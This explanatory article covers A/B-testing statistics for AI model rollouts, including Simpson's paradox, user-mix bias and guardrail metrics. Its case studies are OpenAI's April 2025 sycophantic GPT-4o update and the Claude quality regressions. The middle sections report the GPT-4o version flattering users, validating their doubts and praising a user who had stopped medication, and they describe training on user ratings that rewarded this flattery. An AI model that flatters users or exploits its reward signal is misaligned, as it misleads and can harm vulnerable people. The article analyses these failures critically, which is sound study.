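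*Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) reported that gradual rollouts at Microsoft made it easy to pick the wrong winner for this reason. Pooling can also show a difference where none exists. *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (Levin, 2021) simulated a test at the review site Yelp in which the new version had no effect. The share of users who asked a business for a quote was 15% in winter, when 10% of users had the new version, and 30% in spring, when 50% had it. The pooled rates averaged 20.4% for the old version and 27.5% for the new one.

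The paradox is more dangerous when software sets the traffic split automatically. A bandit algorithm sends more traffic to whichever version has done better so far. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing case in which such an algorithm moved nearly all traffic to message A, although message B had the higher average on most days. That left too little traffic on B to correct the mistake. The same could happen to a developer who let ratings control a rollout.

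### Correcting the comparison

The standard correction is to stratify, which means comparing the models within each day and then averaging the results with the same weights for both. Since each day had a million users, each gets a weight of one half:

old: (2.0% + 1.0%) / 2 = 1.5%; new: (2.4% + 1.2%) / 2 = 1.8%.

The new model is worse by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.45.

Reweighting individual users gives the same answer. A weekday user had a one-in-100 chance of getting the new model, so each one who got it counts as 100 users. Each weekend user of the new model counts as two. The weighted number of thumbs-down is 240 × 100 + 6,000 × 2 = 36,000 out of two million, or 1.8%. For the old model, the weights are 1/0.99 and 2, and the weighted rate is 1.5%.

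Another option is a statistical regression that includes the stage of the rollout as a variable. Levin found that it performed about as well as stratifying when the new version had the same effect in both periods. In the chatbot example the effect differs between the days, so the two methods disagree. The regression gives most weight to days with an even split, so 96% of its estimate comes from the weekend. Its estimate is 0.21 points, with a much narrower interval of 0.17 to 0.25, but the team probably wants to know the effect over the whole week. If traffic were equal every day, the new model would be worse by about 0.34 points over the week.

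The mix of users, like the day of the week, can differ between stages. Unofficial Google Data Science's blog post *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates a week-long test on a fantasy football site, where each user is assigned to a version on their first visit and keeps it. Frequent users tend to arrive early in the week. If the share of arriving users who get the new version rises from 10% to 50% halfway through, a third of the people on the new version are frequent users, compared with 57% on the old one. The pooled results then make the worse version look better, whereas keeping the share at 10% throughout gives the right answer.

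A team could avoid the calculation by using only the people assigned in the final stage. According to the post, this works for day-of-week effects if the stage lasts a full week. It works less well when users keep their first assignment, because the people who first appear in the final stage are less likely to be frequent users.

### Users whom a random split doesn't represent

Random assignment makes the two arms of a test alike, but both can differ from the full population the update will reach, because short tests miss many occasional users. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) imagine a site with 100 heavy users who visit every day and 100 light users who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. If an update raised the thumbs-down rate by 3 points among light users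 only, the test would show a rise of about 1 point, compared with 1.5 points across all 200 users.

Someone who uses a product with probability p on any given day has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of appearing in a k-day test. For a person who opens a chatbot once a week on average, that chance is 14% in one day, 66% in a week and 88% in two weeks. Wang and colleagues show that when a product has many very light users, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, so doubling the length of a test only about halves the bias.

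They use this pattern to estimate what a very long test would find. If h(k) is the effect measured over k days, the corrected estimate is

k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1).

Suppose a seven-day test finds 2.18 extra regenerations a day per 100 users, and the seven estimates that each leave out one day average 2.21. The corrected effect is 7 × 2.18 − 6 × 2.21 = 2.00. In simulated 14-day tests, the ordinary estimate was about 7% too high, and the correction removed nearly all of the error. When the simulation included a novelty effect, the correction removed only about two-thirds of the error. The method assumes that the update doesn't change how often people visit, so it is unsuitable for a regression that drives users away.

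The mix of users can also change during a test in a phone or desktop app. Users may need to update the app before they can join, so the test begins with people who install updates promptly and gradually adds the rest. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) models this, using Microsoft's Edge browser as an example.

Volunteers are another unrepresentative group. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more ways to test models and give feedback before release. These testers can find faults early, but they are probably more enthusiastic and skilled than most users. If the company randomly assigns volunteers to the old and new versions, the result is valid for volunteers, but if it gives them all the new version and compares them with everyone else, the difference may come mostly from who volunteered rather than from the model.

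Companies sometimes compare different mixes of users by accident. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), in *Online Experiments*, describe a Bing test in which a misconfiguration always put Microsoft employees in the control arm. They advise excluding any users who aren't assigned at random.

People also switch accounts and devices. ChatGPT's figure of 700 million weekly users is a count of email addresses and, for people who don't log in, browser cookies, so Chatterji and colleagues expect it to exceed the number of people somewhat. A person with a work account and a personal account may have a different model on each. Their ratings are still credited to the right model, but if the new one puts them off chatbots, they may stop using both accounts, which would make the measured difference between the arms too small. Someone who clears their cookies looks like one user who left and another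 who joined. This usually lowers the measured return rate equally in both arms. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker found a worse case on Microsoft's support site, where a fault stopped cookies from updating properly in only one arm and caused a significant bias.

A test measures an effect on the people who used the product during the test. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021), a review, gives the example of a shopping site whose results from the Christmas shopping week might not hold in the following weeks. The school year could matter as much for a chatbot. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, 18- to 25-year-olds sent 46% of messages, and about a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching.

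### Controls, segments and future users

The simplest fix is to keep a concurrent control arm of the same size as the treatment arm at every stage. In the chatbot example, the weekday control would be a random 10,000 people instead of 990,000. The pooled rates would be 1.02% for the old model and 1.22% for the new one, so the harm would be visible without any correction. Most of the data would still come from the weekend, so the team should also weight the days.

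A control arm the same size as the treatment also avoids a technical problem. Websites often keep recent results in a shared cache to answer repeated requests faster. In one Microsoft test, the much larger control arm filled most of the cache, which slowed the treatment and harmed many metrics. Microsoft fixed this by adding a control group with the same share of traffic as the treatment. If a chatbot reuses stored computations, a new model could look slow in the same way while only 1% of users have it.

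After full release, a team without a long-term holdout can recalculate this week's metric using last week's mix of countries, plans and uses. This corrects only for the shifts the team has measured.

Results by segment show whether an average hides opposite effects. The team should choose a few segments in advance, such as country, subscription plan and how often people used the product in the previous month, and allow for wide uncertainty intervals in small segments. Topics that users raise during the test are unsuitable as segments because the update can change what people ask about. Segments can also reveal a chance imbalance between the test arms. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a test of an advertising algorithm in which the treatment arm had a larger share of people from a group that rarely bought anything. Overall conversion rates looked similar, but the new algorithm did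 better within segments.

The team can also use results by segment to estimate an update's effect on its expected future users. Suppose an update lowers the thumbs-down rate by 0.2 points among English speakers, who make up 80% of users, and raises it by 0.4 points among everyone else. The overall rate falls by 0.08 points. If other languages grow to 40% of users, the same update would raise the overall rate by 0.04 points. This forecast assumes that newcomers will respond like the people who already use the product in their language. If the product hasn't launched in a country, the team has no results from there to reweight and will need a new test when those users arrive.

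## Why the April 2025 GPT-4o test looked favorable

In an A/B test in April 2025, users who received OpenAI's GPT-4o update preferred its answers and came back more often. A change in who was using ChatGPT can't explain this result, because an A/B test compares groups of users over the same period. OpenAI released the update to everyone, then decided within two days that it had to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

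The main official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two posts on the incident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously, for a New York Times investigation in November 2025. A Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' preferences.

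### OpenAI's review and the candidate called HH

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. That model went through four kinds of review:

- offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness;
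- hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to find problems that automated evaluations or A/B tests might miss;
- safety evaluations, some of which could block a release;
- a small A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health. It was adding tests for hallucination and deception, but used these more to track progress than to block launches. A model that flattered well-meaning users could pass all of these checks.

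Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, with slightly different training recipes. They tested on users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

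OpenAI's post describes a vaguer warning. It says that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that some felt the model was "slightly off". The difference matters for judging the decision because vague unease would have given managers little to investigate, whereas if testers had already named the problem, OpenAI could have counted flattering answers in conversations from the A/B test before the launch.

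### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reached all users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
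| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, as Fortune reported. |

The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. By then, users had posted many examples of the flattery. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a review by four former US government technologists, cites one of the more serious examples, in which a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

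OpenAI expanded the rollout from the first stage to all users in two days, so it could not have measured weekly returns between stages even if it had set a guardrail on them. It already had the results of the earlier A/B test, which showed a gain in daily returns.

### Users liked the defect

The simplest explanation for the favorable test is that people enjoyed being flattered, so the sycophancy itself raised the metrics. OpenAI acknowledges that HH was sycophantic, and both OpenAI and its employees report that the people who tried it liked it. But it is an inference that they liked it because it flattered them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) lists other changes in the update, including better skills in science and mathematics and a new approach to saving memories, and some users may have preferred HH for those reasons.

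The inference is still strong. In a randomized experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people chose a version of GPT-4o built to be sycophantic over versions built to be neutral or challenging. The Journal also reported that earlier, unreleased versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. People could therefore like a version much more even when tests showed little gain in capability.

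OpenAI could have separated the causes by testing HH against an otherwise identical version trained without the new feedback signal. If users had still preferred HH, the gains in science and memory could not have explained the preference, because both versions would have had them. No published account describes such a test.

### The same feedback shaped the model and graded it

OpenAI trained HH partly to score well on a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It then used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests.

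The training signals and the A/B test measures may have overlapped further. According to the Journal's report, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two responses millions of times a day and used those choices to train GPT-4o. Side-by-side choices were also among the measures in the A/B tests. Employees called the training method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Engineers continued to rely on user signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

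Suppose a user's rating R depends on how useful an answer is, Q, and how flattering it is, F:

R = Q + F.

If an update lowers Q by 1 and raises F by 3, ratings rise by 2. Training on ratings would encourage this change, and the update would then pass an A/B test that counts ratings. Testing on new users removes the effect of chance in who gave feedback during training, but not the effect of a preference that nearly everyone shares.

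The use of thumbs data in both training and testing is documented, but how much it contributed to HH's favorable result is an inference. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward agreeable answers. The overlap also can't easily explain the rise in daily returns, because none of the accounts describes return visits as a training signal. Training for Meta's V12 had exploited a reward model's errors, and the A/B test exposed the problem because people used the product less. By contrast, people used ChatGPT more with HH, so a measure that was separate from the training was also misleadingly favorable.

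OpenAI attributes HH's sycophancy to several changes, including the use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. This is a reason to test the combined model, not just each change separately. But OpenAI did test the combined model on users, so the combined effect of the changes doesn't explain why that test looked good.

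### Nobody was measuring sycophancy

The best-documented failure is the lack of a metric. OpenAI admits that its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy and that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show the problem in enough detail. Its researchers were studying related issues, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was developing tests for sycophancy, while its competitor Anthropic had created one in 2022.

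OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time, but OpenAI had not turned that rule into a guardrail metric.

The test had no metric for sycophancy, which explains why none of its results contradicted the users' ratings, but not why those ratings rose. If 5% of the old version's responses and 10% of HH's had been sycophantic, an accurate labeler would have needed about 430 responses per arm, each from a different user, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could have collected that many from even a very small A/B test.

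### The version used for comparison was sycophantic too

On April 28, OpenAI restored a version from late March that employees called GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says the restored version was from November 2024, but both newspapers report that it was the March one. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. A February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished in To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, also says the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

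GG's sycophancy is therefore well documented. GG was presumably also the control arm in HH's test, since it was the version HH replaced. If so, even a good sycophancy metric would have understated how much worse HH was than an earlier, acceptable version. Suppose 4% of responses were sycophantic in that earlier version, 10% in GG and 13% in HH. The test would have shown a rise of 3 percentage points, although the total rise since the acceptable version was 9.

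The same thing can happen gradually with a non-inferiority test. If the margin is 1 point and each of five updates makes the model 0.8 points worse, all five can pass if the tests are large enough to measure the change precisely, and the model ends up 4 points worse. A developer can prevent this by comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the current one, or by setting a ceiling on the absolute rate.

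But the poor reference can't have been the main cause of the favorable result. The test had no sycophancy metric, so GG couldn't have distorted a comparison of sycophancy. Users also preferred HH even to a model that already flattered them.

### Size, duration and affected groups

None of these accounts gives the test's sample size, duration or effect sizes. OpenAI says only that it gave the update to a "small number" of users. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that its training had produced a "wow" bump in engagement on dashboards of daily users, but that person was describing the use of user signals in GPT-4o generally, not the results of HH's test.

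HH's flattery was common enough for users to notice it over a weekend, so a shortage of test users can't explain why OpenAI missed it. A shortage could explain why the company saw no sign of the most serious cases, such as encouragement to someone who had stopped taking medication. If a harm affects 0.07% of users, detecting even a doubling of that rate takes about 34,000 users per arm. Without the test's sample size, outsiders can't work out which of these harms it could detect, so this explanation is still an inference.

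The length of the test would show whether users had time to tire of the flattery or come to depend on it. OpenAI's first post says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That describes a short-term focus in developing the update, but it doesn't establish how long the test ran. Novelty may also have helped HH, since users may have been curious about a friendlier model. Daily results would show whether its lead was shrinking. But there are reasons to doubt that novelty was the main cause. The appeal of flattery lasted throughout the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and some people remained attached to GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI retired it in February 2026, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, though most were presumably devoted users who don't represent everyone.

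An average could also have hidden harm to people who asked for personal advice. OpenAI says this use had become much more common over the previous year and had not been a primary focus. Sycophancy can vary by subject in other assistants. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes on his blog, found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these two subjects as exceptions. If HH was most sycophantic in similar conversations, answers about code and homework would have diluted the effect. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without results for each type of use.

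Dilution may help explain why users in the test liked HH while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. An A/B test measures an average, while the number of public complaints grows with the number of users. If one user in 10,000 complained publicly, a test with 50,000 people would produce five complaints, and a release to 500 million would produce 50,000. Users may also have changed their minds after seeing examples that others shared. Someone who is told their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see the chatbot praise another user's idea for a soggy cereal cafe. Participants in a small test rarely see each other's answers.

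OpenAI may also have launched something different from what it tested. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at the company, as writing that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If users in the A/B test had received different instructions, the test would have measured a milder product. The accounts don't cover which instructions those users received. The system message can't have been the only cause, because the Model Behavior team had already found HH too eager to validate users.

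### Why more users would not have helped

Adding users to a test reduces random error but doesn't change what the metric measures. If an update makes answers worse for users but raises the share who prefer them, a larger test will only show that preference more clearly.

Suppose people choose HH over the old version in 52% of side-by-side comparisons because it flatters them. The chance that HH appears to be ahead depends on the number of independent comparisons:

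| Comparisons | Standard error (points) | Chance that HH appears ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |

The developer has about a one-in-three chance of rejecting HH by luck with 100 comparisons, but will almost certainly approve HH with 10,000. A stricter significance threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because a large enough test can meet any threshold when the difference in preferences is real.

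A non-inferiority test on the same ratings has this weakness too. HH would pass easily because the ratings improved. To block HH, the developer would need a guardrail metric that gets worse when flattery increases, such as the share of responses that a labeler marks as sycophantic. It makes sense to work out how many users the test needs only after adding such a metric.

### How OpenAI weighed the testers against the numbers

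OpenAI had good offline scores and a favorable A/B test for the update, but some of its expert testers had doubts. OpenAI says it debated whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Willison's (2025) *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, argues that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI's description of its process supports him. The company had set up the vibe checks to find things that the evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so favorable results from those tests were a poor reason to dismiss what the vibe checks found.

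Whether to act on such a warning depends on how often warnings are right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioral flaw, and that testers object to 70% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 25 updates, of which seven, or 28%, are flawed. If users like flawed and sound updates equally often, a favorable A/B test doesn't change that percentage. If the flaw is flattery, a favorable test can even be evidence of a flaw, because users may like the flawed updates more often. For example, if 90% of flawed updates and 60% of sound ones did well with users, about 37% of the updates that testers disliked and users liked would be flawed.

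In this example, most of the testers' objections would still be mistaken, so giving them a veto would stop many good updates. A short pause would make more sense. Within days, OpenAI could have measured the testers' subjective impression by counting the flattering answers in a blind review of a few hundred conversations from each arm. We can't tell from this case alone how much weight testers deserve in general, because outsiders heard about the warning only after the launch had failed, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out well.

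Other pressures also favored relying on the metrics. The Journal reports that employees could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards and heard about it in company meetings. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, which may have made the testers' doubts seem less urgent. It is unclear who made the final decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including what the approval process was, who was accountable for it and what the threshold for release was.

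### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May post, OpenAI promised to change both what it measured and how it decided whether to launch. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its A/B tests. It would formally consider problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, run an opt-in "alpha" test before some releases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, it had said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

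The clearest evidence of change is that OpenAI began measuring the behavior it had missed. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported the prevalence of sycophancy in early A/B tests as well as an offline score. In October, it added a test set for emotional reliance, one of the subjects its researchers had been studying before the April incident. These results don't show that a bad score would have stopped a release.

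The new measurements could still miss subtler flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's release, calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement, but warns that training against one bad behavior may produce a version of it that people don't notice.

Independent tests partly support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but still failed to recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A metric based on single responses can miss those patterns too.

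There is less evidence that OpenAI changed how it makes decisions. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The following month, OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers into the larger group that trains models after their initial training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. The move could help the team fix problems earlier, but it could also make it harder for the team to object to a model's behavior, because its members now report to the head of the group that produced the model.

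OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback signals would not become too powerful. But in a December 2025 memo, as competition from Google grew, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that it should be at the top of LM Arena. A spokeswoman said that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. These statements are compatible with the memo if OpenAI has guardrails that can override users' preferences, but the memo shows that the incentive behind HH remained. The Journal also reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, though that dispute was not necessarily about safety or tone.

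### How quickly OpenAI corrected the mistake

Some accounts emphasize OpenAI's speed, and DeepLearning.AI's article says it "quickly withdrew" the update. OpenAI recognized the problem two days after the full release, reduced it that night with a new system prompt, and completed most of the rollback by the fourth day. It also explained the failure in unusual detail. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first post on the failure thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. No set of tests can anticipate every problem, so being able to reverse a bad release quickly is an important safeguard.

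OpenAI responded quickly, but only after every user had the update. Its monitoring included user feedback, and complaints had started immediately, so they may have prompted the response, and there is no sign that a guardrail metric did. The company had the testers' warning and the A/B test's conversations before the launch, so it could have investigated while only a small number of people were using HH.

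The rollback also removed only the worst version. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, argues that even after the rollback, GPT-4o appears to have been a major cause of delusions and other harm among users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how many crises the chatbot caused, and OpenAI and some others say its causal role remains uncertain. Some of the cases began before HH existed. Altman received the first puzzling emails in March, from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

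OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users after many of them protested. It retired the model on February 13, 2026. According to people the Journal interviewed, officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

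## Claude regressions that aggregate signals were slow to show

Users liked the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, so their ratings made it look like an improvement. By contrast, Claude users complained in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 that the model had become worse. They were right, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It eventually traced each episode to three separate changes.

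All six changes were to the servers that run Claude or the software that passes instructions to it. None involved retraining a model, and a company may not think to A/B test changes like these.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the share of requests affected only for the first bug:

| Bug | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fix or rollback |
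|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | not given | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | not given | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

The first bug sent some short requests to servers Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made the problem much worse, and it peaked two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted was likely to get a run of bad responses, while others saw nothing wrong. If each request had been routed independently, someone who sent 45 requests would have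 had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request even at the initial rate of 0.8%.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug had been present for months. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. The following August, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault. The shortcut the software used to find the most probable tokens gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

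Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The first bug lasted 30 days before the company deployed a fix, which took another two weeks to reach every platform. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs. The corruption on the two Opus models ended sooner. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had earlier reported a 56.5-hour fault on those models. This is probably the same fault, since the corruption there lasted from August 25 to 28, according to the postmortem.

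### Why evaluations and early deployments missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and deploys changes to small "canary" groups first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding assistant that writes a syntax error may correct it after the program fails, so a benchmark that scores only the finished program would record a pass. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

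The company doesn't explain why the canary groups failed to reveal the bugs. The first bug may have affected too few requests to noticeably change the overall results. Suppose 5% of normal responses and 10% of misrouted ones disappoint the user. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises from 5.00% to 5.04%, and an A/B test would need about 4.7 million users per arm to detect the difference, counting one response from each. The load-balancing change of August 29 would have been far easier to catch. If it raised the misrouted share from 0.8% to 16%, a test would have needed about 14,000 users per arm.

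But the control arm would have needed the old routing or the old load balancing. An ordinary A/B test of a new model would have sent both arms through the same faulty router, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

Anthropic could also have compared responses by the type of server that produced them. With the same disappointment rates, about 430 responses from each type would be enough to detect the difference, provided the misrouted requests were otherwise similar to the rest.

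Detecting the other two bugs required more specific metrics than user satisfaction. For the corruption bug, a developer could count how many English prompts, excluding translation requests, get responses with unexpected Thai or Chinese characters. If the bug affected one response in 1,000, about 3,000 canary responses would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

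To detect the compiler bug, the developer could count how often the most probable token is missing from the candidates, which should never happen. The count would have to come from live servers because the fault depended on batch size. Even then, it might have been unreliable, since turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behavior.

If Anthropic followed its normal process, the second and third bugs passed through small deployments where it wasn't measuring the right thing. However, nobody seems to have thought to test how the load-balancing change would affect answers. Anthropic calls the change "otherwise standard" and says it didn't immediately connect the change to the spike in complaints that day.

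After the incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next episode began less than six months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code and two related products. The underlying models and the API were working normally, so checks on those alone would not have found the problem.

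| Change | In effect | Where it applied | Earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default, on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Internal evaluations found slightly lower intelligence and much less delay |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions left idle for over an hour, on the same models | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff found nothing |
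| Prompt limiting response length | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of internal testing found no regression |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message to users. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, then restored the high default after 34 days and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

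The second change was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Anthropic caches a conversation's recent input so that Claude doesn't have to process it all again at each turn. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and the next message requires processing the full input again. To shorten that input, the team decided to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a session resumed after an hour idle. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again on every later turn. Claude kept working but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their usage allowances unexpectedly fast.

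These idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are routine for some users. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

The third change was a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy.

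### Why the complaints looked like normal variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March but says the reports were hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in feedback. Suppose 5% of users complain in an average week, and outages, holidays and changes in what people work on typically move that figure up or down by 0.3 percentage points. A bug that doubles the complaint rate for one user in 20 would raise the total by 0.25 points, less than an ordinary weekly swing. Having more users wouldn't make the swings smaller, but with a concurrent control group, about 122,000 users per arm would be enough to detect the bug.

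The overlapping dates made the pattern harder to see. From March 26 to April 7, two of the changes were active at once. When Anthropic restored the high effort setting, people who resumed old sessions still had a forgetful assistant, so the fix could easily have seemed not to help. For about six days after April 10, none of the three changes was active. The length limits then arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing the weeks before and after would have mixed the prompt's effect with the new model's.

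Randomization can separate the effects of overlapping changes. If a developer randomly assigns each change to users independently, the groups with and without the length limits will have the same mix of models and effort settings, apart from chance differences. The developer can then estimate the effect of each change and check whether two changes are worse together than their separate effects would suggest.

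Two other experiments hid the caching bug from Anthropic's staff. One, on message queuing, ran only on the company's internal version. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested the public version. The team took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### Which metrics a randomized test would have needed

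Anthropic does not describe a randomized user test of any of the three changes, though it was able to run small live tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's head of growth described another disputed change, apparently to its subscription plans, as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups.

A randomized test would have been more likely to catch the caching bug quickly than the other regressions. The best guardrail would have been the number of cache misses per resumed session. The intended design should produce one miss when a user returns, but the bug caused misses on turn after turn. This count comes from server logs rather than user feedback, and a sequential test could use it directly.

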